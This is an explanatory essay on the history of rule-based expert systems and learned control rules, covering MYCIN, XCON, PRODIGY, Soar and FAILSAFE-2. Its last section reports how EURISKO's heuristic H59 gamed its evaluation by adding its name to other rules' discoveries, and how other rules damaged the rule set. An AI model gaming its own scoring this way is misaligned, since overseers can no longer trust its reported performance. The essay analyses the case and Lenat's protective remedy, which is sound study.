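The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that was not statistically significant. The safety lead alone made almost no difference there, possibly because agents seldom noticed the harm. A lead with authority over every file can only fix a problem that an agent has found, and at least one agent noticed the harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

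## Why large rule-based systems were brittle and hard to maintain

Many *expert systems*, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that did skilled work using rules taken from human specialists, could not detect when a case was beyond them. Some matched the specialists within their own field but kept giving advice in the same way just outside it. This is *brittleness*, abrupt failure outside the cases the designers provided for, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Accounts of expert systems often conflate it with two other problems, hidden dependencies between rules and rule bases that cost too much to keep up to date, though solving one of the three may not help with the others.

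### MYCIN's meningitis test

MYCIN, the Stanford program for which Davis wrote metarules, advised doctors on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. Doctors answered its questions about the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results, and it worked out which organisms might be responsible and recommended antibiotics.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases from hospital records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case using only a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received was added as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions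 then rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
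| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by two. With only ten cases, that is good evidence that MYCIN was on a par with the specialists, but not that it was better. MYCIN was also sparing with drugs. Neither it nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed anything, but in six cases the doctors gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the evaluators would have started with two drugs.

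All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so someone had already established that their cases fell within MYCIN's domain. The test measured how well the program chose treatments for such patients, so it couldn't show how the program would handle a patient whose main problem was something else.

### A patient outside the rules

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reported that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes catastrophic fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

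MYCIN could not detect that a patient might die before a treatment ended. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prints the rule at the top of MYCIN's reasoning. It has the program gather information about cultures and current treatment, decide which of the organisms found need treating, consider what other organisms might be present, and then determine the best therapy. No clause checks whether an antibiotic is what the patient most needs. McCarthy lists what MYCIN could have information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list does not include death, so no rule could compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left.

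MYCIN did detect one sort of unfamiliar input, the name of a bacterium missing from its vocabulary. If the doctor typed *Legionella*, which scientists came to understand only after the program was finished, it replied "unrecognized response". But MYCIN checked only the name, so it accepted the cholera bacterium, which was in the vocabulary.

McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless, because a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. The program did reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limits. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether it was fit to sell. Some would have allowed its sale if someone kept its knowledge up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect its own limitations.

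MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons behind them. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows this reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN had only the prohibition, so it would wrongly block the drug in such a case. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where unusual winds had carried the fungus to people who had not visited the valley where it lives. A specialist could work this out from how infection spreads, but MYCIN could not diagnose it with its rules.

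Designers left out such explanations for a practical reason. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that programs that reasoned from basic principles took such small steps that they were too slow for real problems. Most systems between these and ordinary programs relied on ready-made tactics from experts.

### Hidden order in MYCIN's rules

Davis and King thought production rules would suit fields that consist of many separate situations, and they mentioned clinical medicine as one that people could see this way. Clancey found out how separate MYCIN's rules really were by trying to teach with them. His program GUIDON was supposed to pass the rules on to medical students, but it could not explain why MYCIN used them as it did. Rule 535 illustrates the trouble:

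- **If** the infection is meningitis,
- and there is only circumstantial evidence,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is over 17,
- and the patient is an alcoholic,
- **then** the cause may be pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Only the clause about alcoholism is evidence for these two bacteria. MYCIN tried to settle each clause before going on to the next, so the first three clauses control the order of the investigation. They ensure that the program establishes that there is meningitis before it considers which type. The clause about age keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. Swapping the last two clauses would not change the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN might then ask whether a four-year-old was an alcoholic.

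MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so this arbitrary order could determine which disease it considered first. The notation did not separate medical facts from instructions about what to do next. Clancey's team rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the two separate, but they needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each clause was for.

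Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been thinking of them. An experienced doctor goes straight from the signs to the conclusion because the steps in between are the same from one patient to the next. Engineers called the difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into a program the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. In 1993, Clancey recalled having labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and decided that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

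### Counting the same evidence twice

The numbers in Rule 535 are *certainty factors*, which run from −1 to 1 and represent how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

Suppose a laboratory reports a result that points to *E. coli*, and a nurse copies the result into the ward notes. One rule uses the laboratory report and another uses the notes, each with a factor of 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The notes only repeat the laboratory's result, so the figure should have stayed at 0.5.

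In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) show how to translate these factors into probabilities. A factor of 0.5 means the evidence is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and a factor of 0.75 means it is four times as likely. If the chance of *E. coli* starts at 50%, one report raises it to 67%. Counting that report twice raises it to 80%, and five documents that all repeat it would raise it to 97%.

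Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish two properties that people had been calling modularity. Rules are *syntactically* modular if a programmer can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and *semantically* modular if the others also remain valid. MYCIN's rules had the first property. When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis *H*, they have the second only if, for each piece *E* and any other evidence *e*,

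*p*(*E* | *H* and *e*) = *p*(*E* | *H*) and *p*(*E* | not *H* and *e*) = *p*(*E* | not *H*).

Once we know whether *H* is true, learning *e* must not change how likely *E* is. The nurse's copy fails this test because it is certain to match the report.

Removing the copies would not be enough. In another of their examples, someone draws balls from one of three urns, putting each one back. One urn has equal numbers of black and white balls, one has only white and one has only black. If the first ball is black, the probability that this is the mixed urn does not change. If the first ball is white and the second is black, it must be the mixed urn. The black ball therefore deserves a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a rule can hold only one number. The same problem can happen whenever there are more than two possible answers, and doctors usually have more than two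 diseases to consider.

MYCIN's results suggest that these errors did little harm in the meningitis cases. The risk was greater when someone extended the program, because a new rule could look correct by itself but count evidence that the program had already used.

Heckerman and Horvitz exempt rules whose conclusions are certain. For example, adding more rules cannot make it less true that parallel lines never meet. But a rule can remain true and still fire at the wrong time, as the greenhouse rules did. The best-known maintenance problem in the field also arose in a program that did not depend on weighing uncertain evidence.

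### From 750 rules to 6,200

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers put together from a long list of components. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined incompatible parts. Technical editors checked every order, which held up production. Several attempts to automate the work failed before John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon wrote R1, which DEC renamed XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that the program took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the finished system. DENDRAL generated several candidates and tested them, but R1's rules led it to one acceptable arrangement, so it relied heavily on those rules being up to date.

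| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 750 | Carnegie-Mellon delivers the program |
| About a year later | About 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | It configures every VAX-11 computer that DEC makes in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

The handover was difficult. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit recalls that most of the maintenance group were engineers without expertise in AI, and that none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university. When a sister program for sales staff arrived, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so DEC had to train more people and eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an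 expert system.

The figures for 1987 come from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC responded with a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". A programmer using RIME assigned each rule to a subtask and gave it a role, such as proposing the next step, ruling out a proposed step or carrying one out. This resembles Clancey's remedy for MYCIN because it moves the order of work out of the rules' conditions to where a maintainer can see it. Programmers were still writing the RIME version in 1987, so Soloway and colleagues could assess only its potential.

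The expense seems to have been worthwhile. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university lecture page, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. If that estimate does not already deduct maintenance costs, each of the 3,100 changes could have cost about $8,000 before the saving was used up.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes problems like XCON's in a program that turned astronomers' proposals into the details needed for scheduling. The program was one of very few rule-based expert systems to have entered regular operation, and its maintainers had trouble foreseeing the side effects of a new rule.

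### Common sense, representation or money

Douglas Lenat blamed the failures of expert systems on their lack of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down this knowledge in logical form so that specialised programs could fall back on it. McCarthy had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. The cholera example supports both men, because a program with a rule that medicine only helps living patients might at least have flagged a two-week course.

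Common sense would not have helped DEC much, though. XCON's rules went out of date because the company kept changing its products, and everyday knowledge does not include the dimensions of a new cabinet. Cyc was also a hand-written rule base, far larger than any it was meant to fix. Lenat's team worked on it for nearly four decades and entered millions of facts and rules, but it never became the common foundation he had planned.

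Other critics thought the knowledge was in the wrong form. Heckerman and Horvitz recommended *influence diagrams*, graphs in which an arrow runs from one proposition to another if the first can affect the probability of the second. An arrow from the laboratory report to the ward notes would prevent the double count. Connectionists, who worked on neural networks, wanted programs to learn from examples instead of following written rules. Both proposals address faults in MYCIN, but neither suits XCON as well. XCON's parts either fit together or don't, so better probabilities do not help, and a network trained on past orders has no examples of a new component.

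The strongest evidence that the form of the knowledge matters comes from PROSE, a system that configured AT&T's switching and transmission equipment, described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993). Some of these products changed almost as fast as DEC's, but PROSE's knowledge consisted mainly of descriptions of a legal product, with little about what to do next. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so the number of the first kind can be at most seven minus the number of the second. PROSE could use that constraint both to design a shelf and to check one that a customer had designed. The language detected many contradictions when developers compiled or tested the descriptions, and product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help. With PROSE,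 orders that had taken one to two weeks to reach the factory could be sent at the push of a button.

Wright and colleagues assessed their own system and did not compare it with XCON on the same products. They also thought the real problem was that they could not control when products changed, a problem that exists whatever form the knowledge takes.

This supports a third explanation, that whether an expert system was adopted and kept in use depended mostly on the organisation around it. MYCIN performed as well as the specialists but never went into routine use. XCON needed thousands of changes a year, yet it stayed in use because DEC had a costly bottleneck to remove and was willing to train people. Most of the difficulties Polit lists at the company were managerial: it had too few experts, they were scattered over competing groups, and budgets favoured quick results.

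Money and staff explain well which systems lasted, but not why XCON became harder to change even while DEC was paying for its upkeep. Hidden dependencies between rules explain this better, and DEC's engineers evidently thought so, since they responded by redesigning the language. A larger budget also would not have changed MYCIN's advice on cholera unless somebody had first thought of the case.

### What language models change

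Language models contain much of the knowledge that McCarthy complained MYCIN lacked. Their training text covers dehydration and death as well as antibiotics, so a model can recommend fluids for a cholera patient without a handwritten rule. Users can also describe an unusual case in their own words, whereas MYCIN accepted only single words and stock phrases. And models can learn much of what experts have written down without anyone having to interview the experts.

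Wider knowledge does not guarantee that a model can detect the limits of that knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions they should have declined or queried, such as those with no known answer, missing essential information or a false premise. Increasing model size did little to improve performance. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average, even in mathematics and science. A model that answers such a question makes the same mistake as MYCIN, but across a much wider range of subjects and in more persuasive prose.

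Double counting can also recur with language models. If three copies of one model all approve an answer, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single approval.

Hand-written rules still have their old problems, including the rules people now write to restrict AI agents. Someone has to update them whenever the products, tools or policies they refer to change. A language model can draft a new rule and look for conflicts with the old ones, which should reduce the work. But a rule's purpose may still be hard to recover, as with the age clause in Rule 535, which looks like medical evidence but only prevents a silly question. If nobody recorded the reason for a clause, neither a programmer nor a model can be sure what removing it will do.

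## The running cost of learned control rules

When nobody remembers why a clause is in a rule, one solution is to have the program write its own rules and derive each from a reason. In the 1980s several programs did this for *control rules*, which tell a problem solver which steps to try and which to skip. Their builders found that a learned rule could be correct and still make the program slower. Miller had guessed in 1975 that some critics would take more effort than the bugs they caught, and these programs made it possible to measure that effort.

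### Learning a rule from one example

PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University, used *explanation-based learning*. It took one event from its search, such as a choice that led to a dead end, and used its knowledge of the domain to prove why the event happened. It then kept only the facts used in the proof and replaced the particular objects with variables.

In HACKER's tower problem, a planner that puts A on B before B on C has to take A off again. The proof that this order fails needs only the fact that the hand cannot lift B with A on top. The proof doesn't depend on which blocks these are, so the planner can learn a general rule that to get *x* on *y* and *y* on *z*, it should put *y* on *z* first. It can learn this from one failure only because it already has a complete and correct description of how blocks behave.

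*Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989) describes how PRODIGY learned from successful decisions, failures and unforeseen interactions between goals. A failed choice produced a rule that rejects an option, while a success or an interaction produced a rule that prefers one option to another. If every option but one had failed, PRODIGY learned to select the remaining one. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses Steven Minton's book on the system, reports that most of the useful rules came from failures and interactions. That fits Minsky's view that much of expertise is negative, although PRODIGY learned from successes only when they were complete and had more freedom in learning from failures.

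### The utility problem

A control rule saves time only when it applies, but the program has to test it whether it applies or not. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, therefore argued that the total benefit of a rule must exceed the total cost of testing it. Suppose a program tests a rule *N* times at an average cost of *m*, and the rule applies in a fraction *f* of those tests and saves *s* each time. The total gain is *Nfs* − *Nm*. Dividing by *N* gives Minton's formula for the utility of a rule:

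utility = (average savings × how often the rule applies) − average matching cost, or *fs* − *m*.

A planner for a robot in a building where some doors lock behind it might learn to reject entering a room if every door locks from outside and the robot has no key. The rule is correct, and each time it applies it saves 200 milliseconds of searching for a way out. But it applies at only one step in a thousand, and looking up all the doors takes 1 millisecond at every step. Its utility is therefore 200/1,000 − 1, or −0.8 milliseconds per step. Over 10,000 steps, the rule saves 2 seconds of search but uses 10 seconds on tests. It would have to apply at one step in 200 to break even.

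The same rule can become worthwhile if the planner tests its conditions in a different order. Suppose the robot has its key at 95% of steps, and checking for the key takes 0.05 milliseconds. If the planner checks for the key first and looks at the doors only when the key is missing, the average testing time falls to about 0.1 milliseconds, and the rule now saves about 0.1 milliseconds per step.

Checking learned control rules can take more computation than the rules save, which is known as the *utility problem*. It gets worse as a program learns, because every new rule adds tests to each step.

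### PRODIGY's filter

PRODIGY first compressed each new rule into a form that was faster to test. It then monitored the rule in use and discarded it if the tests took more time than the rule was estimated to save. It kept only about 20% of the rules.

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot among rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. With the surviving rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton also examined the contributions of compression and the utility checks, and Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical. Zito-Wolf was less sure how far the gain would extend, because a rule that removes options at every step should help more as problems get larger, and Minton's results did not clearly show this.

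The filter could also make mistakes. PRODIGY estimated some of the quantities it needed from a single example and treated rules as if they did not affect one another. Gratch and DeJong (1992) found in *COMPOSER* that this could produce planners up to ten times slower than the original. They define a rule's utility relative to the planner that will use it, including the rules that planner already has. For example, two rules might detect the same dead ends. Each takes 0.15 milliseconds per step to run and, on its own, saves 0.2. Either rule is worth adding alone, but with both, the planner spends 0.3 milliseconds to save 0.2.

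### Expensive chunks in Soar

A single learned rule could cause trouble in Soar, the general theory of the mind from Newell and colleagues. Soar is a production system whose rules express preferences among possible steps. When these preferences do not settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal to work it out, then turns the result into a new rule. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) call this process *chunking* in *Chunking in Soar*. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it to facts that were present before the subgoal began. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, or chunk, and the result becomes its action. When the same situation recurs, the chunk gives the answer directly.

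Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, print a simplified chunk that Soar learns from finding a four-step route across a square grid. In words, it amounts to this:

- **If** the current position is point *v*,
- and *v* is connected to *w*, *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, and *y* to *z*,
- and *z* is the destination,
- **then** prefer the move from *v* to *w*.

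The rule is correct and very general, since it works for any two points that are four steps apart. But it replaces a guided search through the grid with an unguided search through Soar's memory, because the part of Soar that matches rules to facts tries every possible way to satisfy the conditions and cannot use heuristics. Each point has four neighbours, so there are 4 candidates for *w*, 16 routes as far as *x*, 64 as far as *y* and 256 as far as *z*. That makes 340 partial matches for one decision, whereas the original search needed only 4 at each step.

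Tambe and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks. Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions that Soar's rules had to carry out in all eight, but in four of them matching slowed so much that it cancelled the gain. The worst case was a magic-square puzzle, where five chunks cut the number of actions to less than a sixth but made each action take 25 times as long, so the total matching time quadrupled. The other four tasks ran five to ten times faster. The four slowdowns were the only such cases in several dozen Soar tasks, but nothing in the system prevented more.

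The remedy was to restrict what rules could express. In the original notation, "connected" could have several values, one for each neighbour. The restricted notation allows only one value for each attribute, so a point has separate attributes for its neighbours above, below, left and right. The chunk from the same route now specifies "up, right, up, right", and the matcher considers only one candidate at each condition. The computation needed to match a rule therefore grows in proportion to its number of conditions.

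The new chunk is also less general, because it covers only destinations two up and two to the right. Soar needs 25 such chunks to replace the original. Together they need 100 partial matches, while the original needs 340. For ten-step routes, the same formulas give 1,210 partial matches for the new chunks and about 1.4 million for the original.

The table shows total run times in seconds for four tasks, with the number of chunks in brackets.

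| Task | Several values: before learning | Several values: after learning | One value: before learning | One value: after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 28.7 | 34.6 (11) | 26.7 | 8.9 (86) |
| Magic square | 13.9 | 18.7 (5) | 12.6 | 2.7 (5) |
| Grid | 23.4 | 12.7 (17) | 19.8 | 3.1 (142) |
| Syllogisms | 8.5 | 0.8 (11) | 7.9 | 0.8 (11) |

The restricted version was at least as fast in every row, even where it needed many more chunks. But the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is, because the researchers hand-picked the extra training runs so that each one taught Soar something it was missing. Without that selection, Soar might take much longer to collect 142 chunks.

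PRODIGY's kind of filter would not have given the same guarantee. Kim and Rosenbloom explain in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* that other methods of making or choosing rules that need little computation could not guarantee that using a rule would take no more computation than solving the problem without it.

### Censors learned in the middle of a search

PRODIGY explained a failure by examining all the alternatives, which took too long to help with the problem it was working on. *On-Line Learning from Search Failures* (Bhatnagar and Mostow, 1994) describes FAILSAFE-2, which learned censors quickly enough to use them in the same search. It did this by accepting incomplete explanations, so the censors were often too broad.

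FAILSAFE-2 stopped to learn when it reached a dead end, when censors blocked every available step, when a step undid a goal it had already achieved, or when it had searched too long without progress. It then looked for a fact that was incompatible with the current goal, traced the failure to the most recent step that had made the fact true, and censored that kind of step from then on.

In one five-block problem, the goal was to put A on B, and the program reached a dead end with A on D. It attributed the failure to the step that put A there and learned a censor against stacking a block on anything but its destination. This censor is too broad, since a valid solution can sometimes include stacking a block temporarily on another, but it does no serious harm because the hand can always put the block on the table instead. Bhatnagar and Mostow call such a constraint *preservable*, meaning that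 at least one solution never violates it.

The program soon learned a much worse censor. At the thirteenth state of the search, FAILSAFE-2 declared another failure while block A was in the hand. Because A was not yet on B, the program blamed the step that had picked A up. The new censor prohibited picking a block up from the table whenever the goal was to put it on another block, which ruled out every solution.

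FAILSAFE-2 could recover from a bad censor because it suspended censored steps instead of deleting them. If it ran out of states to explore, or explored too many without achieving its goal, it assumed that some censor was wrong. It then returned to the suspended state with the most goals already achieved and overruled one censor for one step. If that led to the goal, the program identified the conditions that had made the step succeed and added them to the censor as an exception, like one of Winston's "unless" conditions. This turned the bad censor into a useful one, "do not pick up a block until its destination is clear".

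With learning, this problem took 28 states instead of 187. The censors blocked 56 steps. FAILSAFE-2 overruled nine of those blocks, but only two of the overrules helped it reach the goal. If it had tried those two first, it would have needed 21 states.

In a larger test, the program practised on 50 blocks problems and learned 53 censors. It then solved 50 new problems in 259 seconds. Without the censors it took 8,872 seconds and left five unsolved. Even when the program discarded what it had learned after each problem, it took less than a third as long as it did without learning.

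These gains were over a simple search that tried moves blindly. In a simulated world of robots and rooms, 283 censors made no clear difference. On the eight-puzzle, Bhatnagar and Mostow added 96 censors to a search that already preferred positions closer to the solution. The program visited half as many states but took twice as long, because it had to test every move against the censors. They also tried adding censors to PRODIGY after another program had given it good control rules, but using all the censors did not help. Keeping only the 25 that applied most often and had never needed an exception reduced the number of states by 41% on blocks problems but did not save significant time. In the robot world, the same kind of selection saved 14% of the time.

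### When a slow check is worth keeping

FAILSAFE-2's bad censor shows that Minton's formula needs another term. If a rule wrongly blocks a good step in a fraction *w* of tests, and each wrong block adds *h* of extra search, the rule's utility is *fs* − *m* − *wh*. Whether a check is worth adding therefore depends on how much computation it takes to run, how often it matters and what it wrongly blocks.

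All these quantities measure time, but some checks exist to prevent harm. Suppose a warehouse robot's planner rejects any route that passes through a spot where someone is working on the floor. The check takes 1 millisecond and finds such a route once in a million steps, so it uses about 17 minutes of computing for each collision it might prevent. Judged by speed alone, the check has no benefit, because rejecting a route forces the planner to search for another, and the dangerous route may well be the shortest. But avoiding an injury is worth far more than 17 minutes of computing, so *s* should include the harm prevented as well as the search saved.

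A utility monitor could also easily miss the check's benefit, because the check has a 99% chance of finding nothing in a trial of 10,000 steps. A filter like PRODIGY's would then discard it permanently, whereas Haddawy's car at least kept the exceptions it had no time to check.

FAILSAFE-2's method of recovery is also unsuitable for such a check. A planner that overrules a censor by mistake searches a few extra states, but a robot that overrules a safety check because it has made no progress may hit someone. Tambe and colleagues similarly objected to cutting off any rule that takes too long to match, because the rule might be controlling an important device at a critical moment. It is better to limit a safety check's matching time in advance, as their restricted notation does, than to drop the check once it turns out to be slow.

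However, a safety check is still worse if it blocks safe actions. If the planner rejected every route on any floor where someone was working, the robot would hardly move during the day, and the staff would have a good reason to switch the check off.

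## Generators that gain influence over their own evaluation

PRODIGY's learned rules could not change the estimates the program used to decide which rules to keep. But the rules in EURISKO, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976, could modify any part of the program, including the records that determined each rule's worth. One rule began to receive credit for discoveries it had not made.

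### From AM to EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for making discoveries in mathematics. AM started with simple ideas about sets and with 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) explains that some heuristics steered AM towards promising topics and experiments, while others judged whether the results were useful or interesting. AM rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers this way, but it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had moved into.

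Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that the remedy looked simple. The program would explore heuristics as one more subject and discover new ones. It took about six years to get some successes.

EURISKO stored every concept, from prime numbers to the guns on a spaceship, as a *unit*, a record with named slots. Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that could examine and alter concepts could do the same to other heuristics, or to itself. Davis's TEIRESIAS had put metarules on a separate level from ordinary rules, but Lenat saw no need for the distinction. (EURISKO later defined a class of metarules by itself. It kept the class because running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts.)

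### Worth and credit

Units had worth ratings from 0 to 1,000. The unit for energy guns, a weapon in a war game that EURISKO studied, had two ratings. One measured how useful the guns were on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as fleets that carried them lost simulated battles. The other measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's research, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found little.

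Other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to running heuristics with higher worth, and one of its rules proposed making a more general version of any heuristic that had often succeeded.

Lenat's (1981) log of one run shows how EURISKO recorded credit. At the start, the program had no examples of perfect squares, so a heuristic called H7 proposed looking for some. EURISKO added this to its task list with a priority of 825, a reason, and a tag crediting H7. It then squared some numbers and recorded 200 examples. Another rule used the credit records to find heuristics whose products had led nowhere. It deleted those whose worth had fallen too low, after other rules had examined them for lessons.

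### The rule that added its own name

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not understand what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This gave H59 a better record than any heuristic could be expected to earn by actually contributing. If the program makes 100 conjectures and 10 turn out to be valuable, a good heuristic might contribute to 20, including 4 of the valuable ones, for a success rate of one in five. A rule that adds its name after the conjectures are scored, and only to the 10 valuable ones, has no failures at all. The heuristics that produced those conjectures can stay on the list of contributors, so there is no missing credit to reveal the problem.

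Lenat does not print H59's code, so we can only guess at the change that produced it. The 1981 log shows how easily such a change could happen. A heuristic called H1 proposed making narrower versions of anything that occasionally gave valuable results but mostly gave trash. H1 fitted its own description, since over four-fifths of its results were trash, so EURISKO made five variants of it by altering randomly chosen slots. One of these slots contained the instruction that credited H1 for the tasks it proposed. Another contained the formula for the worth of a new conjecture, which depended partly on H1's worth. In the variant with the altered formula, the worth of a different variant replaced H1's.

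EURISKO also altered worth numbers directly. In the same run, it copied a slot with a worth of 300 and gave one copy a worth of 26 and another a worth of 283. In a run nine days later, it destroyed similar copies because their defining parts matched those of existing units.

EURISKO made many changes and favoured the results with high worth. A change that put a rule's name on other rules' successes would survive for the same reason as one that led to real discoveries. H59 could therefore appear without any rule having a goal of gaining credit.

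### Rules that damaged the rule set

Another new heuristic stated that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should eliminate them. By luck, it was one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had deleted it last, the program would have lost everything it had learned about heuristics. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a project description from three years earlier, had mentioned this possibility, with the example of a rule that destroyed any unit requiring too many statistics and might eventually apply to itself.

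EURISKO could recover from a milder mistake. It had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, so it tried to generalise H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick test for whether the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was never useful more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several prohibitions, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and a broader one was never to generalise the quick test.

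These prohibitions resemble the censors of FAILSAFE-2, which were also often too broad. FAILSAFE-2 enforced a censor until the search got stuck, whereas EURISKO followed each new prohibition with only some probability and recorded the results. The first prohibition and a variant of the second became permanent.

The program was more dangerous when it worked on its own code, which Lenat had written in the programming language Lisp. It discovered that one test for equality was faster than another and used the faster one where it could. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions caused bugs because the faster test sometimes gives a different answer. The program also found a way to overwrite some of Lisp's basic objects, which could wreck the environment it was running in. Changing the code that controlled its main loop always caused a bug.

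### Putting the evaluation out of reach

Lenat found H59's trick especially hard to prevent because the rules could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not change. Like the fixed priorities that settle disputes between modules, this made the system less flexible, since EURISKO could no longer improve the protected code even if Lenat had made a mistake in it.

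Lenat's paper does not specify which code he protected. Protecting the formula for worth would not have been enough if H59 could still write to the list of discoverers, and protecting the list would also have failed if any rule could call the protected code to add a name. The protected code would have to keep its own record of which rules had run and what each had produced, and assign credit from that record alone.

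The structural fault in H59's case was that a heuristic could write to the record used to evaluate it. The rule that condemned all machine-made heuristics had a different kind of access, since it could delete competing rules. Protecting the score would not have stopped this. Lenat would also have had to restrict which rules could delete units, or keep copies to restore deleted ones.

### How much selection the program did

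Much of the evaluation took place outside EURISKO. While it was designing fleets for the war game, Lenat reviewed its results about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He later divided the credit for the program's tournament win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. He also caught H59, whose score of 999 made it conspicuous. He might have missed a rule that attached its name to only a few valuable conjectures.

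Much of the selection also came from how the programs represented ideas, which is the main point of Lenat and Brown's paper. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Small changes often produced sensible concepts because Lisp has close ties to mathematics. AM therefore had many promising candidates before it used any heuristics to evaluate them.

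For a similar reason, Lenat warns against reading much into AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, and bags are a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

The same method failed on heuristics. Their conditions and actions were long blocks of Lisp, some over a page, and small changes almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, such as one for messages to print at the end. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, changes began to produce good heuristics. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Only 11 were valuable new heuristics, and none of those was both powerful and specific to mathematics.

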